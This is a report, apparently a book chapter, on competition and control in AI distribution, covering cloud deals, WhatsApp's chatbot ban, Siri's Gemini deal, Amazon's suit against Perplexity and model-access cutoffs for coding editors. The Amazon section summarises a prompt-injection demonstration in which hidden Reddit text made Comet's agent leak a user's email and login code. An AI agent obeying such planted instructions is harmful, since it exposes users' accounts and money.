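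In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts those payments at 20% of revenue, a figure the companies' announcements did not include. In February the companies had said that the revenue share covered OpenAI's deals with other clouds. If it still does, OpenAI owes Microsoft about $20 million for every $100 million it earns through Amazon, until it reaches the cap.

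The $250 billion order, nearly twice the size of OpenAI's two commitments to Amazon combined, also remained in place. Microsoft listed it in its report for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, along with $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, according to the Polish site CentrumXP. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported that the order was still in effect in late October.

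Microsoft's income from OpenAI kept growing after exclusivity ended. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), it reached $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on Azure, it would need more than six years at the same rate to use up $250 billion.

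Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cited an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traced about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for its data centres and write down a large investment.

### What the cloud controls in a sale

Several clouds now sell the same model, which makes it easier to see what the cloud itself adds. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example keeps its customer letters on AWS and wants an OpenAI model to draft the replies.

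The first obstacle is security approval. A new supplier usually has to pass a review of how it handles passwords, networks and records. The insurer has already approved AWS, and Amazon (2026) applies the same access controls, private connections, encryption and activity logs to OpenAI's models as to its other services. The insurer can therefore skip much of the separate vetting of OpenAI.

Billing through a cloud company can save a customer more than a discount would. Large customers often promise to spend a fixed amount with a cloud company in exchange for better prices. Amazon charges the same price for OpenAI's models as OpenAI does, and the cost counts towards the promised amount. If the insurer has promised AWS $10 million this year but is on course to spend only $9 million, it will owe the last million anyway. It can therefore buy $1 million worth of OpenAI's model through AWS at no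 extra cost, while buying directly from OpenAI would cost it another $1 million.

Bedrock also processes the letters the insurer sends to the model, so the insurer does not have to share anything with OpenAI. Many customers will prefer this, but it deprives OpenAI of the prompts and corrections that Nadella accused AI developers of collecting. OpenAI therefore earns money from sales through the cloud but may learn little about its customers' work.

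Finally, the cloud can run the agent as well as the model. Amazon's Bedrock Managed Agents uses OpenAI's harness but gives each agent an identity within AWS, records its actions there and by default runs it on Amazon's machines. OpenAI (2026) says this saves customers from building the tools and controls themselves. After a year, the insurer could probably switch models more easily than it could move its agents' permissions and case histories from AWS to Azure.

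These arrangements also affect who can enforce a safety rule. In August 2026 Amazon began offering eligible customers two OpenAI services for cybersecurity, including a model trained for that work. Customers apply through OpenAI or AWS, and Amazon says the design prevents anyone from accessing their prompts or outputs. Automatic filters may still stop a dangerous request, but under that design no employee can review a suspicious customer's history. OpenAI and Amazon therefore have to do more of their checking before they approve a customer.

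### Claude on three clouds

Anthropic took investment from both Amazon and Google and sold Claude through both companies' clouds. In late 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Claude became available on Microsoft's Azure as well. According to a summary on invest24, Claude was then the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds.

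Microsoft was selling models from OpenAI's main competitor months before it gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. It also added Claude to parts of Copilot (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). In June it presented its own frontier models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described as a way to depend less on OpenAI. By then, exclusive rights to OpenAI's models were less useful to Microsoft than they had been in 2023.

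Anthropic sells its models through three clouds but still depends on them. With three suppliers, it can turn to another if one runs short of capacity or raises its prices, but it still has to pay for the $269 billion or more of computing it has already ordered.

### Engineers inside the customer

An API only responds to requests, so someone still has to decide which jobs to give the model, connect it to the company's records, check the results and repair the system when something changes. Large companies hire consultants for this, but smaller ones often don't.

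In May 2026 Anthropic, the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and the bank Goldman Sachs set up a company to do that work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as likely customers. Fortune (2026) put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion and described the venture as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. But Anthropic says it will keep investing in its partnerships with Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which already install Claude for the biggest companies.

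Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices whose doctors spend hours a day on notes, billing codes and requests for insurers' approval. The new company's engineers would meet the doctors and technical staff, find out what takes up their time, and build tools that fit the software the practices already use. Anthropic's engineers would help, and support would continue after installation.

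This gives Anthropic a relationship with the customer that it lacks when Amazon makes the sale. It also makes switching harder, because a practice could replace an API in a few days if another model did the job equally well, but would have much more trouble replacing a system that engineers had built around Claude and the practice's own paperwork. Nadella wanted companies to own this layer so that they could change models. A practice that lets Anthropic's venture build it may get better software but have less freedom to leave Anthropic.

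OpenAI has also moved beyond the API with Frontier, a finished platform for managing agents, and has started a partner programme around it called Frontier Alliances.

### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined these partnerships while the exclusive terms were still in force. It ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents, which its staff described in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

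The staff found that the cloud companies had received large ownership stakes and some rights to revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exert control or to receive exclusive treatment. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The cloud companies could also see sensitive information, such as a developer's finances, its customers' usage and details of how its models worked.

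The staff thought these terms might make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and might lead a cloud company to limit computing power for developers it had not invested in. They also worried that cloud companies could use what they learned to build competing products.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chairman days later, voted to publish the findings but rejected these warnings. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about an industry. The staff had said they were not analysing the effect on competition. Ferguson also thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies, which is a reason to avoid heavy regulation but also to stop those companies from controlling their challengers.

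In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority ended its preliminary review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review by Marciniak (2026), reports that the European Commission examined the wider market in 2024 and identified partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power.

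Later events support some of the FTC staff's concerns better than others. OpenAI got out of its exclusive contract, but only after promising to spend another $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft did use what it had learned. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, it told investors that it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to test its products and lower their cost, while also selling its own models to companies such as Shutterstock. Microsoft's licence allows this, so it isn't evidence of misconduct, but it does mean that OpenAI was helping to improve a competitor.

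### Whether a better model loosened the cloud's terms

The simplest reading of April 2026 is that demand for OpenAI's models outweighed Microsoft's contractual rights. Microsoft had a contract and said it knew what the contract meant, but still gave up its exclusive rights. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* cites the head of AWS as saying that growing numbers of AWS customers had been asking for OpenAI's products. Amazon probably would not have invested $50 billion in OpenAI without demand for its models.

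The timing does not fit this reading. If a capability lead loosened a cloud provider's terms, OpenAI should have had its best terms in 2023, when its lead was largest, after it released GPT-4. But that was when it depended most on Microsoft, which had just invested another $10 billion. By March 2026 OpenAI was fourth in Arena's ratings, though close behind the leader. A better explanation for its looser terms is that by then it had other sources of money and computing power, which it needed a very good model to attract, but not the best one.

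OpenAI's behaviour suggests that distribution matters a great deal. It risked a lawsuit from its largest outside shareholder to reach customers who could already buy its models directly or through Azure. That risk would make little sense if companies simply bought the best model wherever it was sold.

Microsoft had its own reasons to give way. As a shareholder, it benefits when OpenAI sells more, including through Amazon, and it had begun to replace OpenAI's models in some of its products. The public terms don't show how much these reasons mattered compared with pressure from OpenAI and Amazon.

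Control over the computing needed to run a model has outlasted control over who may sell it. OpenAI may even be growing more dependent on cloud providers. *Frontier No More?*, by the venture capital firm Madrona, says OpenAI cut its infrastructure target from about $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and now rents some of the computing it once planned to build. Madrona invests in start-ups that would benefit if models became interchangeable, so its broader argument that the model matters less deserves some caution.

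These partnerships benefit customers. The insurer needs fewer security reviews and pays one bill, and Amazon and OpenAI can tune the agent software and the chips to work together. Marciniak accepts that this kind of integration lowers costs, but adds that a customer that has adapted its data, security and staff to one supplier will find it hard to switch. The same investment creates both the savings and the lock-in, so a regulator could not simply ban one and keep the other.

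The lock-in is also weaker for models than for clouds. Bedrock offers OpenAI's models beside those of Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, so an insurer on AWS can compare them on its own work and change developers without changing its billing or security system. That makes model quality more important. But the more agents, records and permissions the insurer keeps at AWS, the less a better offer from Azure matters.

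## WhatsApp, Siri and Amazon's shop: who lets an assistant reach users

Few people choose a personal assistant as carefully as a company can choose a model. They tend to use whatever is already in their phone or messaging app, so the companies that run phones, apps and online shops strongly influence which assistants people try. In 2025 and 2026, Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, Apple chose Google's Gemini models to rebuild Siri, and Amazon went to court to keep an AI shopping agent off its site.

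### Meta closes WhatsApp to rival chatbots

Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp through an API, so an airline's system, for example, can answer passengers inside the app. OpenAI used the API to put ChatGPT on WhatsApp in December 2024, and Perplexity, an AI search company, followed in April 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Meta bans general chatbots from WhatsApp Business API* (2025). Smaller developers, such as Luzia, which focuses on Latin America, also used it.

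In March 2025 Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp without users asking for it. In July the Italian Competition Authority began investigating whether Meta was using its dominance in messaging to impose the assistant on them.

On 15 October 2025 Meta went further and introduced new business terms, which 9to5Mac reproduced. They bar "AI Providers" from the API when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. An airline could keep a chatbot that rebooks flights, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the API. Meta also reserved the right to decide, "in its sole discretion", which companies and services the clause covers.

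The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) named OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft among the companies that lost access to WhatsApp's 3 billion users.

A Meta spokesperson explained the ban by saying the company had not built its systems for the load that chatbots placed on them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). That is plausible, since people send a general chatbot far more messages than they send an airline. But Meta could have limited messages or charged for them, and its own chatbot, Meta AI, uses the same app.

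Start-ups without a well-known app had much more to lose from the ban than OpenAI did. When OpenAI announced its departure from WhatsApp, it said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, most of whom reached it through its own app or website.

### Italy and the European Commission step in

The Italian authority added the new terms to its case in November 2025 and ordered Meta to suspend them on 24 December. The European Commission had opened its own case three weeks earlier, leaving out Italy because the Italian authority was already acting. It later widened the case to include Italy, as Bloomberg (2026) reported.

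Competition law does not usually make a company help its rivals, even when it dominates a market. Under older EU case law, a rival seeking access to a dominant company's facility had to show that it could not compete without that access. OpenAI would have struggled to show this about WhatsApp. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for car displays, the EU's highest court ruled that this test does not apply to a platform its owner built for other companies to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argued that the WhatsApp API is clearly such a platform. The Commission reasoned similarly, calling the ban a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

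Meta tried to settle the matter by letting rival assistants back into WhatsApp in most of Europe from March 2026, but charging them for every message they sent. TechCrunch had reported a rate of about 7 US cents a message for Italy, where the fee began in February. At that rate, a user who gets ten answers a day costs the chatbot's developer about $21 a month. That is slightly more than a standard ChatGPT subscription, and most chatbot users pay nothing. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it still blocked access in practice.

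On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta must keep the terms it had before October 2025 until the investigation ends. Ribera set June 2029 as the latest date. If Meta disobeys, it could face daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

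The Commission has rarely used this power. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, counts one earlier use since the power was created in 2004, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. Ribera's reason for using it here was that a market for assistants could settle on one winner before the case was decided. So far, the Commission has concluded only that Meta appears to have broken the law.

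Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection was weak when Meta made it, because rival chatbots were being charged for the same kind of message that ordinary businesses could send for free. It became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers (Meta, 2026, *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*). Since then, an airline has had to pay to answer its customers on WhatsApp, while OpenAI has not had to pay for ChatGPT's replies in Europe.

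The same policy page, updated in mid-October, shows that Meta's position has changed little. It permits rival assistants only "where Meta is legally required to permit this use case". This covers the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, where messages have been free since 13 May; Brazil, where Meta charges; and Türkiye, where it has not charged since 15 October. Everywhere else, including the United States and India, Meta AI faces no rival assistants on WhatsApp.

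The free access in Europe began about four weeks before the Commission's order. Meta had offered one free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, and the order turned this temporary concession into an obligation. On 20 October the Commission published the full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments about technical strain and about whether rivals need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. No ruling on Meta's appeal had been publicly reported by early December, and the main investigation has no deadline.

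### Apple puts Gemini inside Siri

Apple controls Siri and can choose which model runs it, so it did not need to shut anyone out. In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple said it had chosen the most capable foundation after careful evaluation. The companies did not announce a price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

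Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June. It uses a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips within a three-tier system meant to protect privacy, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said the system never stores users' data.

*Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) distinguishes people who open Google's Gemini app, who are Google's customers, from people who ask Siri a question, who are still Apple's. Apple controls what Siri looks like, which apps it may use and where its requests go. If Apple's description of the privacy system is right, Google also learns nothing from what people ask Siri.

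Two critics think Apple has nevertheless given away too much. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple risks depending on a competitor that could use this as leverage. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, notes that the deal puts Gemini on both main kinds of smartphone, since Google already supplies it on Android. Keeping Google's name off the product gives Apple some protection, because Siri's users might not notice a change of supplier if the new model worked as well. But Apple turned to Google because its own models were not good enough, and the more features it builds on a custom version of Gemini, the longer switching would take.

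Court records show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. If Bloomberg's figure is right, Apple now pays about a twentieth of that for the model behind Siri, which is one of the world's best. These payments are only a rough guide to what each company controls, because they buy different things and search earns advertising money in a way that Siri does not. But Apple could have chosen a model from several developers, whereas Google could buy the default place on an iPhone only from Apple.

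### What the search ruling allows Google to do with Gemini

Those search payments had already led to a lawsuit. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly through exclusive deals for default placement. In September 2025 he decided on the remedies and applied several of them to Gemini to stop Google from using the same methods to dominate AI assistants.

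- Google may pay phone makers and browser companies to install Gemini or give it a prominent place.
- It may not make such a deal exclusive, or stop a partner from offering a rival's AI product on the same device.
- It may not make a phone maker take Gemini in order to get Google's app store, or make payment for one Google app depend on the placement of another.
- It may not make payment depend on keeping Gemini in place for more than a year.

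The US government had asked for tougher measures, including a ban on payments and the sale of Google's Chrome browser. Mehta refused both. He thought a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them, and that AI developers such as OpenAI were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades. But he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

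Mehta's rules on placement mainly concern Google's own products, such as the Gemini app. They probably have little direct effect on the Siri agreement, because the model behind Siri works under Apple's name. The rules would matter if Google also paid Apple to feature the Gemini app. Even then, they would protect Apple's freedom to offer ChatGPT or Claude alongside it, but would not give OpenAI or Anthropic a right to a place on the iPhone.

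### How much a default changes what people use

A default works because many people never change it. They may not know they can, or may think it isn't worth the trouble. In the best-known measurement, from Mehta's 2024 ruling, Bing received about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, and Google received 20%. Google's share of the whole US market was about 90%.

The difference overstates the effect because people who strongly prefer Google often install Chrome, so those who remain on Edge are unusually willing to accept Microsoft's choices. An internal Google estimate cited in the ruling avoids this problem because it concerned iPhone users in general. Google expected to lose between 60% and 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if Apple replaced it as the default. This was a forecast, but Google had good data and was paying billions of dollars a year to prevent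 such a change.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports an experiment that separates the reasons why people stay with Google on desktop computers. When the researchers made people choose between search engines, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many people did not change it back.

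So a screen that asks people to choose may do little, because most will pick the name they know. Getting them to use the alternative for a while does more. This helps explain why Meta wanted to have its own assistant in WhatsApp and keep rival assistants out. Someone who tries Meta AI because it is there may decide it is good enough and never look for another.

Search may not be a perfect guide to assistants. ChatGPT gained its 800 million weekly users without being the default on any major phone, which suggests that people will seek out a product they think is much better. But Meta AI had reached a billion monthly users by May 2025 with models that few experts thought were the best. The two figures are hard to compare because a monthly total includes people who tapped on Meta AI once, perhaps by accident. Still, they show that there are two ways to reach a very large audience, and only one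 requires a leading model.

### Amazon tries to keep out a shopping agent

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask for a phone charger under $20, and the agent searches the site, compares the offers and places the order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised the agent as a person using an ordinary browser and that Perplexity had got around Amazon's attempt to block it.

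Amazon relied mainly on laws against computer hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that the customer's permission was not enough because Amazon owned the servers and had told Perplexity to stay off them. It had a useful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had kept connecting to Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

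A lower court accepted Amazon's argument in March 2026 and temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) recounts. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the customer visits the site and the agent is the customer's tool. Comet works from the customer's own browser, whereas Power Ventures, in the Facebook case, connected from its own computers.

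The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes a little too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The judges ruled only on a temporary ban, so Amazon can continue its lawsuit, and courts in other parts of the country may disagree. The ruling also does not require Amazon to make its site work for agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, although it will have trouble telling an agent in a customer's browser from the customer.

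### Security or exclusion?

Amazon called Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" in its request to the full court (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). Independent research supports some of that concern. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the hidden instructions and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. A shop is full of text written by strangers, including product descriptions and reviews, and an agent logged in to a customer's account can spend the customer's money.

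Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable charger has no reason to favor a sponsored result. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Its "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to other companies' websites to order products for Amazon's customers, which makes it harder to believe that Amazon objects to shopping agents in principle.

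Both arguments can be true, and the remedy Amazon sought helps to distinguish them. If hidden instructions are the danger, Amazon could require an agent to identify itself and ask the customer to confirm each purchase. Those conditions would apply equally to Rufus and Comet. Perplexity objected to special treatment for agents, arguing that its agent has the same rights as the customer it works for. It also had a practical reason to object, because Amazon could easily block Comet once it identified itself. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and barred shops from turning them away for that reason alone would address both problems, but no US court has imposed one.

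### Why Meta could shut rivals out and Amazon could not

Meta had the most direct control. ChatGPT reached WhatsApp through an interface that Meta operated, so Meta could end the service by changing its terms, and only a regulator could reverse that. Amazon could not block Comet this way, because Comet used the same web pages as everyone else. Amazon had to ask a court to keep the agent out, and it lost. An assistant that depends on a platform's API is therefore in a much weaker position than one that can work through an ordinary browser. AI tools that need a company's workplace data have the same weakness.

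Apple's control is the hardest for a court or regulator to limit. Meta went back on an arrangement that other companies already relied on, so the Commission had an earlier arrangement to restore. Apple only chose a supplier for its own product. Other EU rules may still affect Apple. On 9 June the Commission was also rejecting Apple's complaints in a dispute over opening its system to rival AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

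ChatGPT, the best-known assistant excluded from WhatsApp, probably had a better model than Meta AI. OpenAI's models ranked above Meta's in Arena's ratings in March 2026 and on Artificial Analysis's index in November. But those rankings compare models, and nobody has published a comparable test of the assistants as people used them inside WhatsApp. Luzia and Poke, two small assistants that also lost access, may have been better or worse than Meta AI.

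The evidence is mixed on whether Apple chose Google's model for Siri because of its quality. Apple said publicly that Google had the most capable technology. But Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple had found Anthropic's models better than Google's and chosen Google because the deal made more financial sense, partly because of the companies' existing relationship in search. Even if Gurman is right, quality may still have mattered, since Apple would hardly have considered Google if Gemini had been far behind. There is no good public comparison of Comet and Rufus on the same shopping tasks, and a fair one would have to count unsafe purchases as well as successful ones.

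The disputes also left different parties in charge of safety. Apple can check a request before it reaches the model and the answer before the user hears it, so it can impose stricter limits than Google does. On WhatsApp in Europe, OpenAI again sets the rules for ChatGPT's answers, and Meta can no longer deal with a risky assistant by banning all of Meta's competitors. On Amazon's site, the Ninth Circuit has for now left most safety decisions to Perplexity and its customers. If a hidden instruction in a product review makes Perplexity's agent buy the wrong thing, Amazon will probably have to deal with the complaint, even though Perplexity decided how carefully the agent checks what it reads.

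## Cursor, Slack and the Model Context Protocol: access to models and working data

Many programmers use AI through an editor made by a smaller company, such as Cursor or Windsurf. These editors suggest code as the programmer types and include an agent for larger jobs. Users can choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which the editor's maker pays to access through an API. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so the editor maker's most important suppliers are also its competitors.

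### Anthropic cuts off Windsurf

In spring 2025, several news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models, with less than five days' notice by Windsurf's account. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the reported sale was the main reason, because "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had already complained that his company wanted to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused.

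Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other computing companies but had to remove the models from its free tier. Its users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts and pay Anthropic directly. They were already at a disadvantage because, according to The American Bazaar, Cursor and GitHub Copilot seem to have had the newer Claude 4 models on launch day and Windsurf did not.

Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) called the move striking because Windsurf was still independent, as far as outsiders knew. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his staff, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. When Cognition announced the purchase, it said Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic may have found more computing power in those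 five weeks, but the change of owner explains the reversal better.

### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude at the end of July. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety, and that its own API was still open to Anthropic.

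The public lost no access, since OpenAI does not sell Claude. Anthropic also said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, and in late August the two companies published safety evaluations of each other's models. But a developer that benchmarks Claude against its own unfinished model on the same coding tasks also learns where its model is weak, which helps it build a competitor. Under these terms, Anthropic decides whether such a test counts as benchmarking or as building a competitor.

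Ali (2025), in *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach*, compared the cutoff to Facebook's decision to block the video app Vine from its API. Vine had more at stake than OpenAI because it wanted Facebook's users and could not get them elsewhere, whereas OpenAI had its own frontier model.

### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and by subscription, which costs an individual up to $200 a month and includes Claude Code. Some outside tools let people sign in with a subscription to avoid API prices. Suppose a subscriber on the $200 plan runs an agent all day and in a month uses tokens that would cost $1,000 through the API. Anthropic may accept that $800 discount to bring a customer to Claude Code, but it has less reason to subsidise someone else's product.

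In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking tools that imitated Claude Code to use these subscriptions, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the tools produced unusual traffic and did not send the usage reports Anthropic needed to diagnose faults. In April Anthropic also stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company had not designed subscriptions for this kind of use and had to manage its capacity.

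OpenClaw's users could keep using Claude if they paid by usage, and Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had recently joined OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed tool and then locked out open-source developers. OpenAI, meanwhile, let its subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

If capacity were the only problem, Anthropic could have limited each subscriber's usage regardless of the tool. Cherny partly answered this by pointing out that Claude Code reuses text the model has already processed, so the same job can take less computing power there than in a tool that starts afresh. That would justify charging more for use through outside tools, roughly as Anthropic did in April. It is a weaker justification for the January block, which left OpenCode's users with only the full-price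 API.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor that same January. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them that Anthropic was applying a new policy to its major competitors, according to the reporter Kylie Robison. Wu expected the loss to slow their work but push xAI to build its own coding product. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, agreed in June to buy Cursor, and completed the purchase on 14 August.

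SpaceX paid for Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in shares, valuing the company at $60 billion. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that the price for accounting purposes was $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards for staff who stay. Cursor brought in $608 million between the purchase and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

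Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms (by distilling its models). OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. It gave the longest notice the contract permitted, about eleven weeks, but refused to supply new models in the meantime, including Astra, which OpenAI said gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology.

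Cursor's users faced a partial loss, since they could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that this would not restore everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features need a model that Cursor itself supplies. European law offered little help. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider stops serving them.

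Cursor had a substitute in Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July and offered on every plan. But that model was five points behind OpenAI's best on Artificial Analysis's index. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who now works for SpaceX, promised to keep offering models from several developers.

OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now has all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections on how its models and their outputs could be used, and that technical work by both companies had made it possible. The announcement did not describe these protections, so it is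 hard to tell whether SpaceX made a large concession or OpenAI mainly wanted to keep the business.

Either way, each company needed something from the other. SpaceX owned both an editor and a model but still wanted a competitor's models in the editor. OpenAI went back to supplying a customer it had publicly said it could not trust. Cursor also fared much better than Windsurf had in June 2025, partly because it was bigger and had a powerful owner, and partly because the notice period in its contract left time to negotiate.

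### What an editor learns from its users

Part of a code editor's value is the record of how programmers respond to its suggestions. Each time it proposes code, it can store the surrounding text, the proposal and whether the programmer accepted it. Cursor's users supply these judgments while working in a product they pay for, whereas an AI developer would have to pay hired experts for each one.

Cursor explained in September 2025 how it used this record to train Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The hard part was deciding when to suggest nothing, because a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer. Cursor used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned higher scores.

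In Cursor's worked example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and staying silent scores zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected score is

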